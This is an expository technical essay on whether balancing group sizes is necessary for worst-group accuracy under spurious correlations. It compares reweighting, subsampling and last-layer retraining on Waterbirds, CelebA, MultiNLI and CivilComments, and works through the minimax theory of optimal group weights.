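# Is a balanced training set necessary for worst-group robustness?

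## Groups, worst-group accuracy and what "balanced" means

Researchers use Waterbirds, a dataset of bird images, to test whether a classifier recognises an object or only its surroundings. The task is to label each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the dataset by cutting birds out of one photo collection and pasting them onto scenes from another, using oceans and lakes for water and bamboo and broadleaf forests for land. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, while the rest have the opposite background.

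That makes four groups of very different size: 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and only 56 waterbirds on land. Papers disagree about which count belongs to which group. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) and *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) swap both the birds and the backgrounds, so they list 3,498 waterbirds on water and 56 landbirds on water. The dataset's makers give the 56 as waterbirds on land, and *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) lists all four groups in agreement with them.

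A rule could ignore the bird and predict "landbird" on land and "waterbird" on water. It would be right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95.0%) and wrong on the other 240.

A group is a subset of the data, here one pairing of a class label with a background. The background is a spurious attribute because it correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it. The majority groups pair a label with its usual background, and the minority groups are the rest. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. The background rule has an average accuracy of 95% and a worst-group accuracy of zero.

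Real networks do better than that rule, but they can still fail badly on some groups despite high average accuracy. Standard training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss with equal weight on every sample. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 (a common image network) this way on Waterbirds, it reached 97.3% average test accuracy but only 60.0% on the worst group. This failure could not be detected from training accuracy, because the network classified every training image correctly in all four groups. The test set splits each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds, so the average here weights each group by its share of the training set.

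### The other three benchmarks

CelebA has 162,770 training photographs of celebrities, and the task is to tell blond hair from other hair. Gender is the spurious attribute because 94% of the photographs of blond people show women. The smallest group is the 1,387 photographs of blond men.

MultiNLI has 206,175 training pairs of sentences. The task is to decide whether the second sentence contradicts the first, follows from it (entailment) or does neither. The spurious attribute is whether the second sentence contains a negation word such as "never". These words appear mostly in contradictions.

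The CivilComments training set has 269,038 online comments, and the task is to identify the toxic ones. The spurious attribute is whether a comment mentions a gender, religious, racial or LGBT identity. Such mentions are more common in toxic comments than in non-toxic ones.

LaBonte and colleagues give these training counts:

| Dataset | Class | Group size | Group size |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | blond | women: 22,880 | men: 1,387 |
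| CelebA | not blond | women: 71,629 | men: 66,874 |
| MultiNLI | contradiction | no negation: 57,498 | negation: 11,158 |
| MultiNLI | entailment | no negation: 67,376 | negation: 1,521 |
| MultiNLI | neither | no negation: 66,630 | negation: 1,992 |
| CivilComments | not toxic | no identity: 148,186 | identity: 90,337 |
| CivilComments | toxic | no identity: 12,731 | identity: 17,784 |

"Majority" and "minority" fit Waterbirds well but the other datasets less well, so "smallest group" is the safer term. In CelebA, only blond men are scarce and the two non-blond groups are nearly equal in size, so "minority group" means blond men alone. In MultiNLI, only 7% of the pairs contain a negation. In CivilComments, non-toxic comments that mention an identity go against the correlation but still make up a third of the data.

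The table shows a coarse version of CivilComments with four groups, but many papers evaluate on 16 overlapping groups, one for each pairing of a label with one of eight identity categories. Worst-group accuracies from the two versions are not comparable. Two implementations of much the same method scored 70.1% with 16 groups (Kirichenko and colleagues) and 81.8% with four (LaBonte and colleagues).

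### Sample weights and group totals

Standard training treats all samples alike. The natural generalisation multiplies each sample's loss by its own factor, the sample weight. In the notation of Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, the training objective becomes

$$\hat R(w,\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta),\qquad w_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i=1,$$

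where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta)$ for its loss on sample $i$, with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$. Setting every $w_i$ to $1/n$ gives back standard training. The group total is the sum of the weights inside one group,

$$W_g=\sum_{i\,\in\,g} w_i .$$

On Waterbirds, standard training gives 73.0% of the total weight to landbirds on land, 22.0% to waterbirds on water, 3.8% to landbirds on water and 1.2% to waterbirds on land. A weighting is balanced when each group gets 25%. The background then matches the label for exactly half of the weight, so a rule that predicts the label from the background alone has 50% weighted accuracy.

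Balancing the classes does not necessarily balance the groups, and it can leave the spurious correlation unchanged. If landbirds and waterbirds each get half of the weight, split equally among the images in each class, then landbirds on land and waterbirds on water each get 47.5% of the total, and the other two groups get 2.5% each. The background still predicts the label for 95% of the weight.

Equal group sizes are a stronger condition than the absence of a correlation between background and bird type. The Waterbirds validation set has 467 landbirds on land, 466 on water, and 133 waterbirds on each background. These groups make up roughly 39%, 39%, 11% and 11% of the set, which is far from balanced, but knowing the background doesn't help predict the bird type.

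### Three ways to balance

*The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways to balance classes: removing samples, repeating them, and weighting their loss. The same methods can also balance groups.

Balancing Waterbirds by removal means keeping all 56 waterbirds on land, drawing 56 images at random from each of the other three groups, and discarding the rest. The 224 remaining images each have a sample weight of 1/224, and the 4,571 discarded images have a weight of zero.

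Balancing by repetition means copying images in the three smaller groups until each group has 3,498 entries, so each waterbird on land appears about 62 times. In practice, a sampler balances the groups during training by picking one of the four groups with equal probability and then an image from that group. With 4,795 draws per pass, each waterbird on land is drawn 21 times per pass on average, and each landbird on land about once every three passes.

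Multiplying the loss needs no resampling. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, multiply each sample's loss by $1/\hat p_g$, where $\hat p_g$ is the group's share of the training set. Dividing by the number of groups turns this into a factor relative to standard training:

| Group | Images | Images kept after removal | Entries per image after repetition | Factor on the loss | Sample weight after repetition or multiplication |
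|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 56 | 1 | 0.34 | 1/13,992 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 56 | 19.0 | 6.5 | 1/736 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 56 | 62.5 | 21.4 | 1/224 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 56 | 3.3 | 1.13 | 1/4,228 |

Balancing is usually described as raising the weight of minority groups and lowering that of majority groups, which is almost right for these counts. The exception is waterbirds on water, a majority group whose weight also rises slightly because it makes up 22% of the images, just under a quarter.

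Each of the 56 waterbirds on land gets the same weight, 1/224, under every procedure. Each of the other three groups spreads its quarter of the weight over 56 images after removal, or over all of its images otherwise. Averaged over the random draw, removal gives a landbird on land the same expected weight as the other procedures do, since its chance of staying in (56/3,498) times 1/224 is 1/13,992. But the weights match only on average, and in large networks removing and reweighting can produce quite different classifiers.

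Names for balancing methods are inconsistent across papers, as LaBonte, Hill and colleagues warn. They use "subsetting" for what Idrissi and colleagues call "subsampling". Idrissi and colleagues use "reweighting" to mean changing how often a sampler picks an image, without changing the loss.

### Retraining only the last layer

In a neural network classifier, the earlier layers turn an input into a list of numbers called features, and a final linear layer turns the features into a score for each class. Last-layer retraining freezes the earlier layers and refits only the final layer.

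The version by Kirichenko and colleagues starts with standard training on the full, unbalanced training set. They then discard the last layer, compute the features of a held-out set, and fit a new linear classifier to a balanced subset of that held-out data. The classifier is a logistic regression with a penalty that pushes the coefficients of unhelpful features to zero. The balanced subset contains every sample of the smallest group and the same number from each other group. They fit ten classifiers, each on a different random draw, and average them. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%.

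Kirichenko and colleagues tested a standard network on Waterbirds images and then on the same kind of birds against plain grey. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8% with the backgrounds and 93.7% without them. A network trained on balanced data scored 94.7% on grey. Even a network trained without any minority images went from 38.4% to 94% when the backgrounds were removed. The networks trained on unbalanced data had learned the features that describe the bird, but their last layer put too much weight on the background.

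Qiao and colleagues give three reasons why the method suits the study of sample weights. First, with the standard cross-entropy loss and a squared penalty on the coefficients, the problem is strongly convex, so each choice of sample weights leads to exactly one classifier. Second, because so few parameters are free, it is practical to compute the second derivatives needed to work out how that classifier shifts when a weight changes. Third, a linear layer with a penalty has limited capacity, whereas a large network can fit every sample and end up much the same whatever the weights. According to Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, retraining also takes less than a minute on ordinary hardware once the features are stored, so one can try many weightings.

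When the features are frozen, nothing can recover information they have lost. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, report that networks sometimes discard key attributes before the last layer, and that using features from all layers improves worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. A finding about the best weights for frozen features may not hold for a network that is still learning its features.

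### Helpful, sufficient, necessary

People run three claims about balancing together, and each needs different evidence.

The claim that balancing helps means only that training with equal group totals gives better worst-group accuracy than standard training. Comparing the two on a given dataset shows whether this is true for that dataset.

Balancing is sufficient if giving every group the same total weight in training always produces good worst-group accuracy. One dataset where a balanced model still does badly refutes this, and MultiNLI is such a dataset. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues found that balanced weights did slightly worse there than standard training.

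Balancing is necessary if no weighting with unequal totals can do as well. This is the strongest of the three claims, and wording in the literature tends to suggest it, though no one argues for it. For instance, *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) states that "the re-training phase requires a group-balanced subset of data". This correctly describes the procedure by Kirichenko and colleagues, but the success of a balanced procedure doesn't show that robustness requires balance, because it doesn't show how untried weightings would perform. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024) argue in *Optimizing Importance Weighting in the Presence of Sub-Population Shifts* that the usual weights, which only correct for group frequencies, are generally not the best ones when data are limited.

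A weighting with unequal totals would refute necessity if it did as well as the balanced one on the same data and the same features. The data and features must be the same because worst-group accuracy varies widely between papers even with standard training. On Waterbirds, standard training reached 60.0% in the main experiment of Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 74.9% in the paper by Kirichenko and colleagues, and 85.5% in the one by Idrissi and colleagues, who tried 50 settings and chose the best by worst-group accuracy on validation data. All three used a pretrained ResNet-50. Tuning and training details account for this 25-point spread, so a comparison across papers can't isolate the effect of the weights.

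"As well" also needs some care, because accuracy on a small group is a noisy estimate. The CelebA test set contains 180 blond men, so an accuracy near 90% on that group has a standard error of about two points. For the 642 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds test set, the standard error at the same accuracy is a little over one point.

LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar retrained the last layer with balanced classes instead of balanced groups and kept the rest of the training procedure the same. On Waterbirds, the two tied in worst-group accuracy, at 92.6% and 92.4%. They retrained on validation data, where each kind of bird is already split evenly between backgrounds, so balancing the classes also balanced the groups, and the tie doesn't show that group balance is unnecessary. On CelebA, class balance leaves blond men with about 3% of the weight, and worst-group accuracy was 73.7%, compared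 with 87.0% for balanced groups.

On CivilComments, class balancing gives the four groups roughly 31%, 19%, 21% and 29% of the total weight. Worst-group accuracy was 80.4%, against 81.8% with equal group totals, a gap within the variation between runs. This counts against the strict claim that the totals must be equal, but it is only weak evidence against the looser claim that they must be roughly equal. Stronger evidence would be a weighting much further from 25% each that still performs about as well.

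## What balancing achieves and where it falls short

Idrissi and colleagues provide the broadest evidence for balancing. They ran seven methods on all four benchmarks, with the same tuning budget for each method and five runs per setting. Four of the methods only balance the data, by class or by group, either by removing samples or by changing how often they are drawn. Standard training is the baseline.

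The other two methods adjust weights according to the network's errors. Just Train Twice trains one network briefly, then trains a second on data that repeats every sample the first misclassified. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, gives each group a total weight and keeps raising it for groups with high loss. Just Train Twice needs no group labels in the training set, while group DRO needs them for every sample.

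These are the worst-group test accuracies, in percent:

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Just Train Twice | 75.6 | 85.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 74.1 |
| Classes balanced by removal | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 69.6 |
| Classes balanced by sampling | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
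| Groups balanced by removal | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Groups balanced by sampling | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Balancing the groups raised the average by about five points over standard training. It matched group DRO within the margin of error on every dataset except MultiNLI. Removal took five minutes per pass through the data, compared with 39 for group DRO. It also depended less on strong regularisation than sampling did. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues had also studied this difference between removal and reweighting.

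Gaps of two or three points in the table mean little. MultiNLI's three classes are nearly equal in size, so balancing them by removal discards only 309 of 206,175 pairs. Yet the score is 2.7 points lower than with standard training.

Group DRO's 8.4-point lead on MultiNLI is too large to dismiss in that way. Its group totals are generally unequal, so here unequal totals beat equal ones on the same data and with the same tuning budget. But both the totals and the network's features kept changing during training, so the result doesn't show that a fixed unequal weighting would do as well.

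Idrissi and colleagues suggest that the correlation in MultiNLI is too mild to justify discarding the data needed to remove it. Few sentences contain a negation, so balancing the groups by removing examples keeps only 9,126 pairs, about 4% of the data. Lost data can't be the whole explanation, because removal keeps only about 3% of CelebA, and worst-group accuracy there still rose by six points.

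All of these scores also depend on group labels in the validation set, which are needed to choose a model by worst-group accuracy. When Idrissi and colleagues chose by average validation accuracy instead, the methods lost between 10 and 24 points. Group balancing by removal dropped from 78.8% to 68.4%, below the 73.5% that standard training had reached with group labels used only for model selection. The labels therefore helped more in choosing a model than in training one, and a comparison of two weightings is fair only if both used the same selection procedure.

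### Balancing only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues call their version of last-layer retraining deep feature reweighting. It needs group labels for the validation data but not for the training data. The CelebA validation set contains 182 blond men, so each of the ten classifiers is trained on a balanced subset of 728 of the 19,867 images. Averaging the ten classifiers brings in more images from the larger groups while keeping each fit balanced. Kirichenko and colleagues choose the penalty strength on half of the validation data and then refit on all of it.

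| Dataset | Worst group, standard training | Worst group, last layer retrained | Worst group, group DRO | Average, standard training | Average, last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

Refitting one linear layer on balanced data was enough to match group DRO on three datasets and come within three points of it on MultiNLI. Average accuracy fell by up to five points. Some loss is expected because the average weights each group by its share of the training set, where the spurious attribute helps prediction.

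This procedure fits the last layer to images that are balanced and that the network was not previously trained on. Either difference could be responsible for the gain.

To separate the effect of balancing from that of retraining, LaBonte and colleagues retrained the last layer of a standard network on held-out data without any balancing. Worst-group accuracy rose on Waterbirds, from 72.4% to 87.5%, but barely changed on CelebA (44.1% to 45.4%) and fell on CivilComments (63.8% to 54.7%) and MultiNLI (67.4% to 64.5%). Waterbirds is the only one of the four datasets whose held-out data are closer to balance than its training data, which suggests that balance caused the improvement.

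Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, reach the same conclusion from a more systematic comparison. Retraining on a held-out set improved greatly on standard training when that set was better balanced across groups than the training set, but gave no improvement when the two sets had the same group balance. Their measurements didn't support the explanation they first suspected, that unseen data help because a network's features collapse towards one point per class for its training samples but not for new ones.

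### How much worst-group data is enough

LaBonte and colleagues also varied the amount of worst-group data. They began with a group-balanced retraining set, removed part of the worst group, and replaced it with samples from the other group in the same class, which kept the set's size and class balance fixed. On CelebA, the balanced set has 92 images per group. With 25% of the worst-group data kept, the set has 23 blond men and 161 blond women, so blond men make up 6% of it.

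On Waterbirds they reduced both minority groups, on CivilComments the toxic comments that mention an identity, and on MultiNLI the two non-contradiction groups with negations. Worst-group accuracy, in percent, was:

| Worst-group data kept | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 72.4 | 44.1 | 63.8 | 67.4 |
| 2.5% | 53.5 | 61.1 | 75.3 | 67.3 |
| 12.5% | 63.1 | 72.0 | 75.5 | 67.6 |
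| 25% | 73.6 | 78.2 | 75.5 | 67.8 |
| 50% | 83.2 | 83.7 | 75.8 | 67.9 |
| 75% | 86.5 | 87.0 | 76.1 | 68.0 |
| 100% (balanced) | 90.4 | 88.7 | 76.1 | 68.3 |

LaBonte and colleagues report that an average of 67% of the gain remains with a quarter of the worst-group data, but their figures for the four datasets (6.7%, 76.5%, 95.1% and 44.4%) average 56%. Neither average is very informative, because the datasets behave so differently. On MultiNLI, the entire gain is 0.9 points, less than the variation between runs. On Waterbirds, the smallest settings leave fewer than ten worst-group images, too few for stable results.

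On CivilComments, a retraining set with group shares very far from 25% each performs about as well as a balanced one. With 2.5% of the worst-group data, toxic comments that mention an identity make up about 0.6% of the retraining set, while toxic comments with no identity mention make up over 49%. Worst-group accuracy was 75.3%, compared with 76.1% for the balanced set. Runs differed by about five points at every setting, so the exact accuracy is uncertain, but the mean hardly changed. Nearly all of the improvement over standard training on this dataset seems to come from balancing the classes.

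On CelebA, by contrast, halving the number of blond men lowered accuracy by five points, and cutting it to a quarter lowered accuracy by more than ten. A small departure from balance caused no drop larger than the noise. Accuracy was 87.0% with three-quarters of the blond men, who then made up 19% of the set.

The experiment never gave the worst group more than an equal share of the training set. On Waterbirds and CelebA, accuracy was still rising when the set reached balance, so we can't tell from these results whether balance is best or whether a larger share would raise accuracy further.

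On average over the four datasets, retraining on the full held-out set with only the classes balanced reached 94% of the worst-group accuracy achieved with balanced groups. Retraining with no balancing reached 76%. The shortfall from class balancing came from CelebA, where it still gives blond men very little weight, and MultiNLI, where it changes almost nothing because the classes are already equal in size. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy was 64.7% with balanced classes and 70.8% with balanced groups.

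LaBonte and colleagues trained a network on 95% of the training data with balanced classes, then retrained its last layer on the other 5%, again with balanced classes. Compared with class-balanced training on all of the data, this raised worst-group accuracy from 66.3% to 74.1% on CelebA and from 60.2% to 80.7% on CivilComments. The gain, which they called a "free lunch", remained puzzling because both parts of the data have the same group imbalance. Hill and colleagues attribute it mainly to class balancing, which indirectly brings the groups closer to balance. They also found that retraining can recover the accuracy of an optimally class-balanced network if the original training balanced the classes less well.

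Another method from LaBonte and colleagues suggests that group balance may not explain everything. Selective last-layer finetuning picks the held-out samples on which the final network and an earlier snapshot of it disagree most, then adjusts the last layer on those samples. On MultiNLI, only 4% of the selected samples came from the worst groups, compared with the 33% needed for balance, yet worst-group accuracy was 70.7%, practically the same as with balanced groups. On CelebA, 2% came from the worst groups, and worst-group accuracy was 83.9%, three percentage points lower than with balanced groups.

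These shares somewhat understate the worst groups' weight if the class-balanced sampling used in the finetuning raised it. The method also chooses particular samples, so the comparison changes more than the group totals. Still, it suggests that the choice of samples can matter as much as each group's total weight. Hill and colleagues concede that equal group shares may not maximize worst-group accuracy, though they often come close.

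### When a balanced training set is not enough

Making the groups equal in size removes the correlation between the label and one labelled attribute. Whether that makes a classifier robust depends on how the data were generated. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) study this in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* using causal graphs, diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. They balance the data so that the label $Y$ and the attribute $Z$ become independent, mostly by removing samples.

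In the favourable case, a hidden common cause makes $Y$ and $Z$ correlate, but each affects its own part of the input. Waterbirds is close to this, since the bird and the scene come from separate photographs. Call the part of the input that is causally linked to the label but not to the attribute $C$, and the rest $R$. Schrouff and colleagues prove that balancing works if, in the original data,

$$R \perp (Y, C)\mid Z \qquad\text{and}\qquad C \perp Z \mid Y,$$

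where $\perp$ means "is independent of". Once the attribute is known, the rest of the input must add no information about the label or about $C$. Once the label is known, $C$ must add no information about the attribute. The best predictor on the balanced data then uses $C$ alone, and its average loss stays the same however strongly $Y$ and $Z$ correlate at test time. The conditions are sufficient, not necessary.

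Schrouff and colleagues used images of handwritten digits to build an example that meets these conditions. The label is whether the digit is small or large, and the attribute determines whether a strip of noise is red or blue. Balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 38.0% to 83.6%.

They then changed one thing: the colour now depended on both the label and the attribute. The strip was red only if both were 0, and blue otherwise. At test time, the colour followed the attribute alone:

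| Label $Y$ | Attribute $Z$ | Colour in training | Colour at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | red | red |
| 0 | 1 | blue | blue |
| 1 | 0 | blue | red |
| 1 | 1 | blue | blue |

When each of the four groups makes up a quarter of the training data, label and attribute are independent, but every red image still has label 0. A network can therefore reach high training accuracy by predicting 0 on red images and classifying blue ones by their digit. At test time, this rule misclassifies every image with label 1 and attribute 0. The trained network had a worst-group accuracy of 0.0% and an average accuracy of 67.2%, close to what the rule would produce. Balancing could not help because colour still carries information about the label when the attribute does not.

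A more ordinary failure occurs when a second spurious attribute is left unbalanced. When Schrouff and colleagues added a green cross whose position also correlated with the label, and balanced only for the noise colour, worst-group accuracy was 55.5%. The same could happen in any dataset with group labels for only one of several shortcuts.

They suspect such a hidden attribute in CelebA. Training on balanced data raised their network's worst-group accuracy from 31.4% to 67.4%, and pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, raised it to 72.6%, still about 15 points below the average accuracy. This explanation is uncertain because Kirichenko and colleagues reached 88.3% on the same task with a different pretrained network and a balanced last layer. Weak features or the small balanced training set of 4,096 images could explain part of the gap.

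A linear classifier fitted to balanced data is limited by the information in the network's features. Kirichenko and colleagues made images with a simple digit in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half, where only the bottom half determines the label. Networks trained with the two halves perfectly correlated scored 0% on the worst group. A linear classifier fitted to their frozen features on balanced data could still classify the bottom half when it showed a digit or a piece of clothing, but when it showed a car or a truck, the features held too little information for high accuracy.

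### Unequal shares that match balance

In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether balance is the only good choice. They varied the share of each class and, within each of the two classes, how often the attribute agrees with the label. Each of these three quantities took seven values from 12.5% to 87.5%, giving 343 training mixes in which a single group's share ranged from 1.6% to 77%. They fine-tuned a full network on every mix for versions of Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and UrbanCars, a dataset of cars on urban and rural backgrounds.

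On all four datasets, many unbalanced mixes did about as well as the balanced one, and some did better. The measure was adjusted accuracy, the unweighted average of the group accuracies, which can stay high while one group does badly. With 343 mixes, a few are likely to beat the balanced one by chance, so the results are stronger evidence that unbalanced mixes can match it than that they can beat it.

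Their theory gives a reason to expect near-ties between the balanced mix and others. In a simplified model with normally distributed features, no mix can beat the balanced one, because adjusted accuracy is the accuracy on balanced test data, which training on the balanced mix optimises. But some quite different mixes do almost as well. The balanced mix has an adjusted accuracy of 92.1%, and a tenth of all mixes reach at least 91.8%.

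Pan and colleagues also use the model to calculate which direction of change in the group shares brings the fastest gain, and it often does not point straight towards balance. They resampled a version of Waterbirds to the resulting unequal shares. With repeated samples, worst-group accuracy was 54.1%, against 36.6% for balanced shares. Balancing was a weak baseline here, since the original data without any resampling gave 37.6%.

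With removal, the reported worst-group accuracy is 84.8% for the unequal shares and 83.7% for balanced shares. The balanced result can't be right as printed, because its adjusted accuracy, which is an average over groups, is 77.7%, and that average can't be lower than the worst group's accuracy.

Pan and colleagues' last-layer experiment bears more closely on whether balance is necessary. They took deep feature reweighting and selective last-layer finetuning and changed only the group shares, using the unequal ones from their calculation and keeping the retraining set the same size. Both methods kept their worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA. However, the calculation aims at adjusted accuracy, and they leave open whether shares that raise it must also help the worst group in general.

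## The best group weights when data are unlimited

With a finite training set, a weighting can fail because it leads to the wrong model or because a small group gives a noisy estimate of its own loss. Unlimited data remove the second problem, because each group's average loss then equals its expected loss, which depends only on the model and not on the group's size. The remaining problem is to choose the total weight on each group that leads to the model with the lowest worst-group loss.

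That model need not have the highest worst-group accuracy, because training usually minimises a convex loss such as cross-entropy instead of classification error, which is hard to optimise directly. *Minimax Group Fairness* (2020) calls its algorithm for minimising the largest group error a "principled heuristic" when a convex loss replaces classification error.

### From the largest loss to the group weights

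Write $L_g(\theta)$ for the expected loss of model $\theta$ on group $g$. The aim is to solve

$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;L_g(\theta).$$

The maximum is awkward because the worst group can change as the model changes. Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, set out the standard way around this, which is to add a ceiling $M$ and push it down:

$$\min_{\theta,\,M}\;M\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_g(\theta)\le M\ \text{ for every } g.$$

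Each constraint gets a multiplier $\lambda_g\ge 0$, a price for exceeding the ceiling. Adding the priced constraints to the objective gives

$$M+\sum_g\lambda_g\bigl(L_g(\theta)-M\bigr)=\Bigl(1-\sum_g\lambda_g\Bigr)M+\sum_g\lambda_g L_g(\theta).$$

If the multipliers did not sum to one, moving $M$ could drive this expression to minus infinity. With a sum of one, $M$ drops out, and the problem becomes

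$$\max_{\lambda}\;\min_\theta\;\sum_g\lambda_g L_g(\theta).$$

The inner problem is ordinary weighted training, and the multipliers are the group totals $W_g$. The outer problem is to find the totals that give the highest weighted loss after training.

A weighted average can't exceed the largest of its terms, so the value of this second problem is never above that of the first. The two values are equal if the loss is continuous and convex in the parameters, and the set of allowed parameters is convex, closed and bounded. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, there are totals $\lambda^*$ for which the best worst-group model $\theta^*$ also minimises the weighted loss. Other models could also minimise it, but a squared penalty on a linear last layer makes the minimiser unique.

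At the solution, the weighted average of the group losses equals their maximum $M^*$. This is possible only if every group with positive weight has a loss of exactly $M^*$, so

$$\lambda^*_g\,\bigl(M^*-L_g(\theta^*)\bigr)=0\quad\text{for every } g.$$

A group whose loss is below the maximum therefore gets zero weight. The groups with nonzero weight all have the same loss, but their weights need not be equal.

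With unlimited data, we can test whether equal total weights are best by training a model with them and comparing its group losses. If the losses are all the same, no model has a lower worst-group loss, because a model's worst-group loss is at least its average loss across groups, and the trained model already has the lowest average. This argument doesn't need convexity. If the losses differ, some other weights usually give a lower worst-group loss.

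### A two-group example

Suppose the model has one parameter $t$. Group A has loss $t^2$, and group B has loss $(t-1)^2+0.2$. A's loss is lowest at $t=0$, where it is 0, and B's is lowest at $t=1$, where it is still 0.2.

If B has weight $w$ and A has weight $1-w$, the slope of the weighted loss is $2(1-w)t+2w(t-1)=2(t-w)$. Training therefore ends at $t=w$.

| Weight on A | Weight on B, and $t$ | Loss of A | Loss of B | Worst loss |
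|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.64 |

Equal weights give a worst-group loss of 0.45. Moving a tenth of the weight from A to B lowers it to 0.36, where the groups' losses are equal. Moving another tenth raises it to 0.49, which is worse than with equal weights.

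If we replace 0.2 with a general constant $c$, the losses meet at $t=(1+c)/2$. Equal weights are best when $c=0$, and the best weight on B rises with $c$, reaching 1 at $c=1$.

If $c=1.2$, B gets all the weight, so $t=1$, A's loss is 1.0 and B's is 1.2. A's loss is four times what it would be under equal weights, but A still gets no weight because B's loss is higher.

Equalising the two losses would require $t=1.1$ and a negative weight on A. Both losses would then be 1.21, so both groups would be worse off. Minimising the largest loss is therefore a different aim from equalising the losses. The two aims also gave different results in the experiments on real data in *Minimax Group Fairness*, where minimising the largest loss gave an overall error no worse than equalising did, and some groups did markedly better.

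### When one group is harder than another

The constant in the example stands for loss that no available model can avoid, for instance because some photographs are blurred. Słowik and Bottou warn that a group with deficient data can dominate the problem, so that small gains for that group come with a massive loss of performance on the other groups.

Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, give a small example. The task is to estimate a mean under squared loss. One group always has the value 0.1, while the other is a fair coin that gives 0 or 1. The only allowed estimates are 0.3 and 0.6:

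| Estimate | Loss, constant group | Loss, coin group | Worst loss | Worst excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Minimising the worst loss selects 0.6, which lowers the coin group's loss by 0.03 and raises the constant group's by 0.21. Agarwal and Zhang propose minimising the largest excess loss instead, which selects 0.3. A group's excess loss is its loss minus the lowest loss that any allowed model achieves on it.

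*Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) also uses excess loss, on the grounds that raw losses are comparable only when the groups have the same lowest achievable loss. The lowest achievable loss can differ even between two groups from the same population, if one group's records include an additional test that helps prediction.

In the worked example, the excess losses are $t^2$ and $(t-1)^2$ for any value of the constant, so equal weights are best under this criterion. So whether balance is optimal depends partly on which losses one compares.

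Excess loss isn't always the better criterion. Agarwal and Zhang also construct a case where one model has losses of 0.5 on the first group and 0.9 on the second, and another has losses of just above 0.5 on the first and 0.4 on the second. The second model looks clearly preferable, and minimising the worst loss selects it. But the excess-loss criterion narrowly selects the first model, because a third model has zero loss on the first group.

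Słowik and Bottou generalise both criteria by subtracting a chosen constant from each group's loss before taking the maximum. They show that any weighting is then optimal for some set of constants. Whether a balanced training set is optimal therefore depends on how the groups are compared. Worst-group accuracy compares raw accuracies, with no adjustment for groups that are harder to classify.

### Symmetric groups

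Equal weights are optimal when a reflection or relabelling of the problem can swap any two groups without changing the available models or their losses. If weights of 0.4 and 0.6 were optimal for two such groups, 0.6 and 0.4 would be too. The lowest achievable weighted loss is a concave function of the weights, so the midpoint, 0.5 each, must do at least as well.

*MixMax* (Thudi and Maddison, 2024) uses two mirror-image groups with inputs $x$ spread evenly between 0 and 1. The probability of label 1 is $0.5+0.5\cos(\pi x)$ in one group and $0.5-0.5\cos(\pi x)$ in the other, so in an equal mixture it is one half at every input. The best model for that mixture has a cross-entropy loss of $\ln 2$ in both groups, and no other model has a lower worst-group loss. But it is useless as a classifier, because the groups have opposite label probabilities and the inputs don't show which group an example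 came from.
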